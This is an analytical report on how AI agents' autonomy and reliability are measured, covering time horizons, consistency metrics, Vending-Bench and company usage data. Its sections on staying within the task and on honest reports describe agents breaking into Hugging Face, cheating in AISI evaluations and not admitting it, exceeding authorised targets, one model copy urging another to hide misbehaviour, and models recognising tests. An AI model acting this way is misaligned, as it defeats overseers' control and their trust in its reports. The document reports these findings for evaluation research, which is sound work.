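Every measured 80% horizon is shorter than predicted, most by about half or more. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is ten times shorter. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold but the 80% horizon grew only sevenfold, so anyone who follows only the 50% horizon, METR's headline figure, will overestimate how quickly agents have become able to complete longer tasks reliably.

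Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from METR's method. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. In an analysis published in March, METR (2026) altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Errors in the human completion times also widen the gap. A rough correction for them gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, about a sixth as long, though METR warns against relying on the exact numbers.

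Another cause is the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is 16 hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22 instead of the 0.32 that a single half-life would give. The ratio is lower because the harder tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, while the easier ones account for most of the successes at long lengths.

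Failure rates might also change during a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or bed in:

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/h)^k}$$

This is Ord's constant-rate model if $k$ is 1, but if $k$ is less than 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, generally between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Less than two weeks later, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant rate was probably wrong. With $k$ at 0.6, the 80% horizon is $0.15h$, close to most of the measured ratios. For an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon, the 99% horizon drops from ten minutes to under 40 seconds.

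This evidence doesn't establish that agents become safer the longer they work. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can reproduce METR's logistic curve exactly whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. Every model in the table meets that condition except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which narrowly misses it. The same curve is even compatible with a failure rate that rises within every task. Ord raised the possibility of such mixtures in a footnote to the original paper, and a mixture seems the more cautious interpretation until someone tracks failures within individual runs.

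Zhao also tested the assumption behind all these models that the first hour of a long task is as hard as the same work done as a separate task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got every step of a 24-step chain of simple arithmetic right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for much of the effect. Both models are small and did the sums without tools, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a leading agent. If leading agents do show the effect, breaking a long job into separate short ones could make each part more reliable.

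The curves differ most at high reliability levels. According to Ord, Hamilton's Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic fit does, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. An employer who needs 99% reliability will have to test for it directly. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent tasks with no failures.

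The uncertainty matters even at an 80% success rate, which claim 2 requires on eight-hour tasks. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 13 hours under Ord's original model and about four hours at Opus 4.6's measured ratio. So even for software, a 50% horizon of 40 hours isn't enough to tell whether an agent meets claim 2's standard.

### Consistency across repeated runs

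An average success rate may not show how predictable an agent is. An agent that averages 50% might always solve the same half of its tasks and always fail the rest, or it might have an even chance on every task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running each of $T$ tasks several times. If $\hat p_i$ is the share of successful runs on task $i$, outcome consistency is

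$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(2\hat p_i - 1)^2$$

The predictable agent scores 1 and the coin-flipping one scores close to 0, given enough runs. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure means little without the average success rate.

On METR's tasks, leading agents are more like the predictable agent. The high share of unanimous results that Nguyen and Fithian found is one sign of this. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, in which the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row was only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If every task of a given length were equally hard and the runs were independent, a 50% chance of four successes in a row would require an 84% success rate on each run, so the horizon would be even shorter than the 80% horizon.

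Besides consistency, Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness, predictability and safety. To test robustness, they make tools time out, rearrange the data or reword the instructions, then measure how much of its original accuracy the agent keeps. To test predictability, they compare the agent's stated confidence with its results, because a supervisor who could rely on that confidence would need to check only the work the agent was unsure about. To measure safety, they combine how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results. They leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

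The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. They concluded that consistency and predictability needed the most work. This is a useful warning against assuming that an agent with a higher benchmark score is more dependable. But their overall reliability score also penalises an agent for taking a different route or spending a different amount each time, which many users wouldn't mind if the result was right. The study came out in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the strongest agents now on sale.

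### Recovery, and a simulated business

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, argues that evaluators should also measure recoverability in any system that acts on the world or keeps a memory. On long tasks, recovering from mistakes may matter more than avoiding them. The agent in the earlier example, which had a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 100 steps, finished only 37% of its jobs. If it noticed and repaired nine out of ten of those mistakes, it would finish 90%, even though it made mistakes just as often. A tester can measure recovery by planting the same fault, such as a corrupted file, halfway through each run and counting how often the agent notices it, repairs it and completes the job.

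METR saw signs of improvement as early as 2025. In the samples of failed runs that its staff read, a newer model adapted after mistakes much better than an older version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat the action that hadn't worked.

Simulated businesses test recovery over much longer periods. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025, an agent runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Each decision is easy, but the agent has to remember what it ordered and when the goods will arrive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with average assets of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with.

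The bad runs often began with a small error, such as assuming that an order had arrived when it hadn't. The agent then based further decisions on the mistake without checking it. In one run it decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context window filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them. The model is now many generations old, and its results don't show what current agents would earn. The test is still a good design for judging autonomy, because the spread between the best and worst runs is as informative as the average, and a supervisor would have caught most of these errors quickly.

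### Staying within the assigned task

An agent can complete its task and still do something its user never authorised. Evaluators therefore need to measure conduct separately, because an agent may raise its success rate by breaking the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is strong evidence that an agent can show initiative without being trustworthy.

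The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often models break the rules of a test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI counts any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut to the goal as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With that many runs, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

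Even a much lower rate could matter to a heavy user. If an agent has a 1% chance of cheating on each job, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 independent jobs is 63%. But ordinary work may prompt less cheating than a hard cybersecurity test, so AISI's percentages are not reliable estimates of how often agents cheat in everyday use.

AISI also found that cheating was unrelated to capability, according to CyberScoop, and its researchers suspect the cause is how companies train their models. If so, more capable agents won't automatically behave better or worse. But the same rate of cheating is more serious in an agent that can do more damage.

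How often an agent misbehaves depends heavily on the situation. Informed by the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether an agent will go beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, nearly four times its cheating rate in AISI's tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the test.

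That is a large improvement, but a developer that writes a test after an embarrassing failure has every reason to fix that particular failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and tells readers to weigh the result alongside evidence that the model can recognise when someone is evaluating it. An agent that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

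### Honest reports of failure

A supervisor can cope with an agent that often fails if it admits its failures. If the agent hides them, the supervisor also has to check the work that looks finished. Impossible tasks are a good way to measure honesty because the only correct response is to report that the task can't be done within the rules, and testers can count how often the agent does so. They can also ask an agent afterwards what it did and compare the answer with its logs.

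Present models do poorly on this. In AISI's tests, they generally failed to acknowledge that they had cheated, and when a user challenged them, fewer than half said the cheating was wrong. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and 25 of them combined overreach with deception. The list shows that overreach and deception can occur together outside tests designed to find them, but it can't show how common such behaviour is, since nobody knows how many runs were uneventful or how many incidents went unnoticed.

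Fewer observed incidents may not mean that an agent is more honest. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI shared internal incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught them, because monitoring that picks up clumsy misconduct would probably pick up something worse. METR warned that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer incidents, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Outside testers can't settle this by examining a model before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

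## Reading records of real work: how much agents do without help

A test shows how an agent handles tasks that a tester chose. Usage records, the logs that AI companies keep of their customers' and employees' sessions, show how it handles real work, with vague requests, missing files and users who change their minds. They also include the help that agents get, which most tests rule out, and a record of when a person stepped in is the most direct evidence of an agent's autonomy. But only the companies have the logs, so outsiders see only the summaries they publish.

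### Who picks the tasks, the grades and the figures

Users choose what to delegate, so a success rate can change even if the agent doesn't. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents at OpenAI succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Suppose a team at first delegates only the second kind of task, then switches 39% of its requests to monitoring. Its success rate would rise from 25% to 46% with the same agent. Conversely, if users give an agent harder work as they come to trust it, its success rate may stay flat while the agent improves.

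AI models often judge whether each task succeeded and how long it would have taken a person, because there are too many sessions for people to read and many are private. If a grader passes 10% of failures and fails 10% of successes, a true success rate of just under 4% will appear as 13%, and a true rate of 31% will appear as 35%. Random errors matter most when success is rare. A grader that tends to mistake tidy work for good work would be worse, because it would overrate the agent whatever its true success rate.

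Leaving out unclear cases also hides uncertainty about the success rate. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear, the published rate is 57% (40 of 70), although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

Finally, companies choose what to publish. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. The redacted evidence might not have settled much, since METR thought a lot of it had several plausible interpretations.

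It would help if companies published the same figures on a fixed schedule with a fixed method, so they couldn't quietly drop disappointing ones. OpenAI has come closest, but it updated its method for its latest comparison and, EconoTimes reports, gave no date for the next one.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

In the February study that introduced the "deployment overhang", Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. To see the most ambitious uses, Anthropic looked at the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, that length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

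Almost all percentiles below the 99th changed little, so the growth in unattended work came from a tiny share of turns. A figure like this can also change without anyone working differently. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled within about six weeks. If one turn in 1,000 had lasted over 45 minutes and new users then doubled the number of turns by adding only short ones, just one in 2,000 would have lasted that long. The 99.9th percentile would have fallen even though existing users worked as before. Anthropic also suspects that turns became shorter partly because people had returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

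Agents may be able to do longer jobs than the 45-minute figure suggests. If an agent takes half an hour to do a job that would take a person four hours, the turn lasts only 30 minutes. If it splits the job among three subagents (other agents that it starts itself), the turn might last only 10 minutes. A better agent can therefore have shorter turns. A turn also ends when the user has no more work to give, or when the agent asks something it could have worked out alone. The figure is thus compatible with the five-hour time horizon that METR had given Claude Opus 4.5.

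Records from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence that agents came to need less help. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Interventions could also have fallen because people stopped checking, but then one wouldn't expect the success rate to rise. The evidence is weakened by the fact that the two figures don't cover the same sessions, since the success rate is only for the hardest tasks. Claude itself also judged which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded.

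#### Approving less and interrupting more

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. If interruptions were independent, a beginner would have a 40% chance of interrupting at least once in ten turns, and an experienced user a 61% chance.

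Anthropic's explanation, that people move from approving steps to watching and stepping in, is probably right, but other things could contribute. People who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, and some people may just have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which need more correction.

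Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that the agent can detect its own uncertainty to some degree, although Anthropic cautions that it may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

When the agent stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%, and to ask for approval in 11%. Claim 3, the strongest of the three claims set out earlier, exempts requests for permissions and passwords, so the last two groups, almost a quarter of the stops, wouldn't count against it.

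People also interrupt agents for different reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, but in 7% the user had got enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Counting every interruption as a failure would therefore make agents look more dependent than they are.

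#### Agents built by Anthropic's customers

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool requests from agents that its customers had built on Claude. It couldn't join these requests into whole sessions, so it had Claude judge each one from its context. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Involvement was lower on complex jobs (67%) than on very simple ones (87%), probably in part because approving each of hundreds of steps is impractical. These rates of involvement are probably too high, since Claude sometimes detected a human where there wasn't one, though a person may also have reviewed the finished work without leaving any trace in the request.

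Software engineering made up almost half of the requests, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Long chains of requests count more heavily in such a sample, which raises programming's share. Even so, in early 2026 the records contained much more evidence of autonomy than of generality.

### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

OpenAI's figures are closer to a time horizon, because the company groups delegated tasks by how long they would take a person. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the following estimates, from OpenAI's November report, of how often agents completed tasks without anyone stepping in.

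| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Between March and October, agents' success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, so task length came to matter less. Agents were 1.8 times as likely to complete a shorter task as a longer one in March, but only 1.3 times as likely in October.

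These are big improvements, but agents are still far from meeting claim 2, which requires 80% success on eight-hour tasks in each occupation, mostly without interventions. If AI research is one of the occupations, 35% success on tasks of four to eight hours is well below that requirement. The figures don't refute claim 1, because it covers only programming that tests can check and allows one intervention in the median task.

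#### A changing mix of tasks

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, so the table doesn't measure the agents' ability alone. Its September account gives some idea of the changes by sorting agents' output with a scheme from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they did more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

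Agents are good at monitoring, so its growth would raise the average success rate. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the average, so the net effect could be in either direction. Doubling the success rate without a better agent, as in the earlier example, would take a very large shift towards easy work, so much of the improvement is probably real.

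Some evidence from September doesn't depend on a model's grading. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical support in one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that the requests had moved to. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues who needed help fixing their experiments. Researchers who still needed human help would presumably have kept asking for it, so agents must have become useful at troubleshooting. But troubleshooting is a fairly narrow kind of work, and it soon becomes obvious whether a repair has worked.

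#### Interventions and agent-workdays

The unaided success rate leaves out tasks that agents completed with some help, even though an agent that needs one correction in a day's work can still save a researcher most of the day. In October, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. In OpenAI's September account, over half of the successful tasks of that length had needed an intervention. If that were still true in October, the success rate including assisted tasks would be over 70%, but the share needing help has probably fallen, so the total is likely lower. OpenAI would have to publish how many interventions each task took, and how many minutes of human time they used, for readers to tell a useful assistant from one that needs constant attention.

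Agents' total running time has grown even faster than their success rate. OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. Before June, its research organisation used less agent time than human working time. By mid-August, it used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The Rundown AI reports that the average in October was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

This doesn't mean each researcher has the equivalent of five or six assistants. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times the running time yields 3.1 times the scientific output. An agent that watches a training run all night may log a full workday for a job a person could do by checking the run a few times.

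We can roughly estimate what the extra hours are worth from a survey in OpenAI's November report. The median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, six people with agents then produce as much as ten without, or 1.67 times as much per person. Dividing the extra 0.67 human workdays by 5.7 agent-workdays suggests that each agent-workday adds about an eighth of a human workday. The true figure could be very different, because the question was hypothetical and researchers might value colleagues for reasons other than output. But it would have to be about eight times as high for an agent-workday to match a human workday.

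Averages also hide large differences between users. In September, Fortune described a few people who were comfortable running many agents and a majority who used them sparingly. By October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Spending was still very uneven. At public prices, the median researcher spent $2,400 a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile spent $23,000. The median had quadrupled from about $600 in mid-August, though some of that increase may reflect a move to more expensive models rather than more work.

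The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development came from people, but that Codex had helped produce important insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that human researchers' advantage in ideas would last. These are impressions from people inside the company, but they fit the task data, in which agents did a lot of building and monitoring and very little planning.

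### Work led by Claude at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to measure the share of its AI research and development that AI performs, out of a total that includes work nobody delegated to AI. This avoids one weakness of success rates, which can be high because people delegate very little. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the measure as a way for the public to see how far AI has begun to build its own successors.

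Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's internal AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The term comes from an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement, through assisting, collaborating and leading, to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude reached at least the collaborating level in over 90% of the work but wasn't fully autonomous in any of it.

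To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a tree whose lowest level has 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The index weights tasks by how long they would take people, so a category that would take 1,000 hours counts ten times as much as one that would take 100.

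The jump from under 1% to 26% looks dramatic partly because Claude counts as leading a task only when it does most of the work. Suppose Claude did 45% of every task in February and 55% in August. The share of work it led would rise from zero to 100%, even though its contribution grew by only ten percentage points. The real change can't have been that uniform, but many tasks may have been just below the threshold in February. Publishing the share of work at every level for every month would show whether they were.

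A list of tasks drawn from July could also exaggerate the change, because cheap agents make it worthwhile to do some work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as running hundreds of extra checks. If the index includes such work and weights it by the time a person would have needed, Claude's share goes up even if Claude hasn't taken over anything people used to do.

The phrase "under human supervision" also needs careful interpretation, because people can't look at most of what the agents do. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. An automatic monitor checked actions before they ran and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed finished work and flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 went to a person. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, and the staff who assign the work presumably check its quality separately.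 Still, a person may supervise a task by assigning it and accepting the result, while knowing little about what the agent did in between.

The 26% is compatible with OpenAI's higher success rates because the two measures have different denominators. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their work and agents completed 46% of that half unaided, agents would have done 23% of the total. So the published figures are consistent with the companies being in much the same position.

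Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such measures. These evaluators could start by grading a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's grades. If they rated far fewer tasks as led by Claude, the 26% figure would have to be lowered.

### Naam's argument that benchmarks mislead

The writer Ramez Naam argues that data from real work contradict the best-known forecasts of AI progress. The gaps mentioned earlier, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, come from converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon, then comparing that with the company's internal time horizon. Both time horizons are at 80% success.

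Naam also compared the internal horizons with the horizon of the best models of 1 September, which the conversion put at 26.7 hours. The ratios were even larger, at 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. They imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

OpenAI's October success rates support a figure close to twelve minutes, even though the agents complete nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. If each group of tasks is placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a logistic curve through 46% and 35% reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The curve is very flat, so requiring higher reliability makes the horizon much shorter. The 16-minute figure is an extrapolation far below the shortest tasks in the table, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

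Naam also claims the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The same rough calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.3-fold. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would imply nearly fourfold growth over those seven months. So progress on real work seems to have been slower, but how much slower depends a lot on the required success rate.

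Naam blames benchmarks' bias towards tidy, checkable problems, and METR accepts that its own tests share this bias. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

#### The conversion between indices

Critics replied that the Epoch Capabilities Index might be the wrong starting point. A small error in the index can become a large error in hours, because time horizons grow exponentially. If the horizon doubled with every five points, for example, a score ten points too high would make the estimated horizon four times too long.

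The ratios of 133 and 177 are probably too high, judging by METR's own results. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a working week, its 80% horizon is probably between four and 13 hours, as calculated earlier. The converted figure of 26.7 hours is two to seven times as long. The ratio of 33 gives a converted horizon of about 6.6 hours, which is within that range.

The gap also appears without the conversion. METR measured an 80% horizon of 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February and was presumably weaker than the models OpenAI's researchers used in the autumn. That is about six times as long as 12 minutes, so a faulty conversion can't be the only reason for the gap, though it may have exaggerated it.

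#### Impossible tasks

Another reply is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make a bad idea work, or to use data that don't exist. METR mostly uses tasks that at least one person has completed, so the agents it tests rarely fail for this reason.

Impossible tasks matter a great deal at 80% reliability. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent can't reach 80%, and its 80% horizon is zero. If 15% of the tasks in each of OpenAI's October groups were impossible, removing them would raise the success rates to 54% and 41%, and the 80% horizon on the fitted curve from 16 minutes to about 34. Removing 30% would raise the horizon to nearly 80 minutes. The four to 13 hours estimated for GPT-6 Astra would then be only three to ten times as long.

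So impossible tasks could explain much of the gap only if they are common. OpenAI could check this by giving its researchers a random sample of the tasks that agents failed. If people completed nearly all of them in about the estimated time, impossible tasks could not explain much of the gap.

Some of the remaining gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a problem, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who knows the company's code. If newcomers take four times as long, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about eightfold. Assuming that 15% of the tasks are impossible roughly doubles the internal horizon, which further shrinks the gap to about fourfold. These corrections are guesses, but they suggest that Naam's ratios reflect both a real weakness in the agents and differences in measurement.

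#### Differences between companies

Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic may be far ahead, which would also explain why METR found faster progress there.

Grendel1209 (2026) makes the opposite inference in a comment on the forum LessWrong (*Grendel1209's Shortform*). Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI's records should also show a large effect. In those records, researchers' use of agents has risen about tenfold since July and lines of code per person have also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off.

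That is a reasonable argument, but the number of experiments is an imperfect measure of progress. Experiments need computing power, which agents can't create, and a researcher with better tools might run fewer but better ones. In September, when experiments per researcher were at a record high, OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown a lot, so the earlier rise wasn't clear evidence for agents either.

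A large lead by Anthropic is a weaker explanation for the size of the gap. Google's internal horizon is about as short as OpenAI's, so the short horizon isn't unique to OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. Anthropic's horizon could well be two or three times as long as OpenAI's, but a 30-fold difference would probably be obvious to customers who use both companies' agents. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing unaided success rates by task length, as OpenAI does. An 80% horizon of several hours would be strong evidence against Naam's general conclusion, and one of 10 or 20 minutes would support it.

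## Counting the people and firms that use agents

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual users, so their records are a poor guide to how far agents have spread. User counts and surveys cover far more people, but their results vary widely. Surveys taken within about a year of each other put the share of organisations using agents between 17% and over 60%. One reason is that some figures measure breadth (how many people or firms use agents at all), while others try to measure depth (how much of their work they hand over to agents). A firm where one employee has tried an agent counts as much towards breadth as a firm that runs fifty agents every day.

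### Building a measure of adoption

Anyone who counts agent users has to decide what an agent is. The easy way is to go by product. Johnston and colleagues did this in their study of Codex, counting everyone who opened Codex but not people who opened only ChatGPT. The products overlap, though, since ChatGPT also calls external tools. It did so in 21.9% of turns during one week of June 2026, compared with 60.3% for Codex.

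Counting only the users of agent products could leave out many people who use ChatGPT as an agent, because ChatGPT has over 1.2 billion weekly users. If a tenth of them triggered a tool in a given week, that would be 120 million people, more than three times as many as use OpenAI's agents. Most of them probably shouldn't count, since a single web search hardly makes the model an agent. A better rule would count a person only if the model made several tool requests in a row, say five, without anyone directing it. A company could apply that rule to its own logs.

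The next choice is which population to count. Someone with a work account and a personal one may be counted twice if the count is of accounts rather than people. A share also depends on its denominator. Johnston and colleagues divide by everyone who was active on ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, so their figure for organisations is a share of people who already use OpenAI's products at work. The share of all office workers must be much lower.

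User counts also need to separate people who try an agent from those who use it regularly, because early users may not stay. Ten million weekly users could be the same people every week or a largely new group each time. Counting distinct users over four weeks helps to tell these apart. A total of 12 million would mean that most are regulars, while 35 million would mean that most tried the product and left. ChatGPT Agent, for example, lost about three-quarters of its weekly users within months of its launch.

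Surveys also measure use of AI in general rather than use of agents. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that about 41% of US workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. About 35% had used it in the previous week, but only 12% had used it daily. The figures for agents must be lower.

No single number measures how deeply people and firms use agents, so evaluators can look at how long the delegated tasks are, how many agents a person runs at once, how much customers spend and what share of the work agents do.

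### OpenAI's study of Codex

The Codex study is useful because it measures breadth and depth for three groups with the same method. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. The table shows how unevenly those users were spread in June.

| | Personal accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | 0.7% | 17.3% | 97.9% |
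| Codex's share of all text generated | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved workflow that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The denominator is all users of ChatGPT or Codex in the first two rows, and all Codex users in the last two. Saved workflows, which OpenAI calls skills, are instructions for recurring jobs. They are a good sign of regular use, because few people would write instructions for a tool they were only trying out.

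Codex use was far more widespread in organisations than among personal accounts, but users in both groups worked with it in similar ways. About two-thirds of each group ran one agent at a time. Inside OpenAI, 28.6% of users had at least five running at once at some point in the week. Even there, the median employee's agents ran for only 2.5 hours a day, while those of the top 1% ran for about 71 hours or more, which is possible because the study adds up the hours of agents running in parallel.

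The text shares in the table depend on a small number of heavy users. For the average engineer with an organisational account, Codex produced 26.8% of the text that ChatGPT and Codex generated, but for all those engineers together it produced 88.3%. For example, if nine engineers each generate one page in ChatGPT and a tenth generates 91 pages in Codex, the average engineer's Codex share is 10%, but Codex's share of all the pages is 91%. The average is closer to a measure of how widely engineers use Codex, while the total mostly reflects what the heaviest users do.

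#### Tasks of more than eight hours

In December 2025, 2.1% of Codex users with personal accounts sent it at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. Over the same period, the share who sent at least one request that would have taken an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

Some people were surely delegating longer jobs, but a measure based on each person's longest request also rises when people make more requests. If every request has a 1% chance of passing eight hours, someone who makes two requests in a month has a 2% chance of being counted, and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. Heavier use could therefore produce the whole increase without any change in the typical request. Publishing the monthly share of all requests that pass eight hours would show how much of the increase comes from people delegating longer jobs.

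The hours are also estimates, made by a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, which read requests from 0.1% of personal accounts, all of whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. Johnston and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 competitive programming puzzles, where its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average of the five fastest human times. That shows it can tell long puzzles from short ones. But the fastest people solve such puzzles in far less than a day, so the test is weak evidence that an "eight-hour" request would really take eight hours. Agents also don't finish every job they are given, as the success rates of OpenAI's own researchers show.

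#### What a vendor can and can't establish

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, objected that every figure in the study came from OpenAI. The study's six authors all list OpenAI as an affiliation, two of them as paid contractors. OpenAI sells Codex, so it benefits from reports of rapid adoption.

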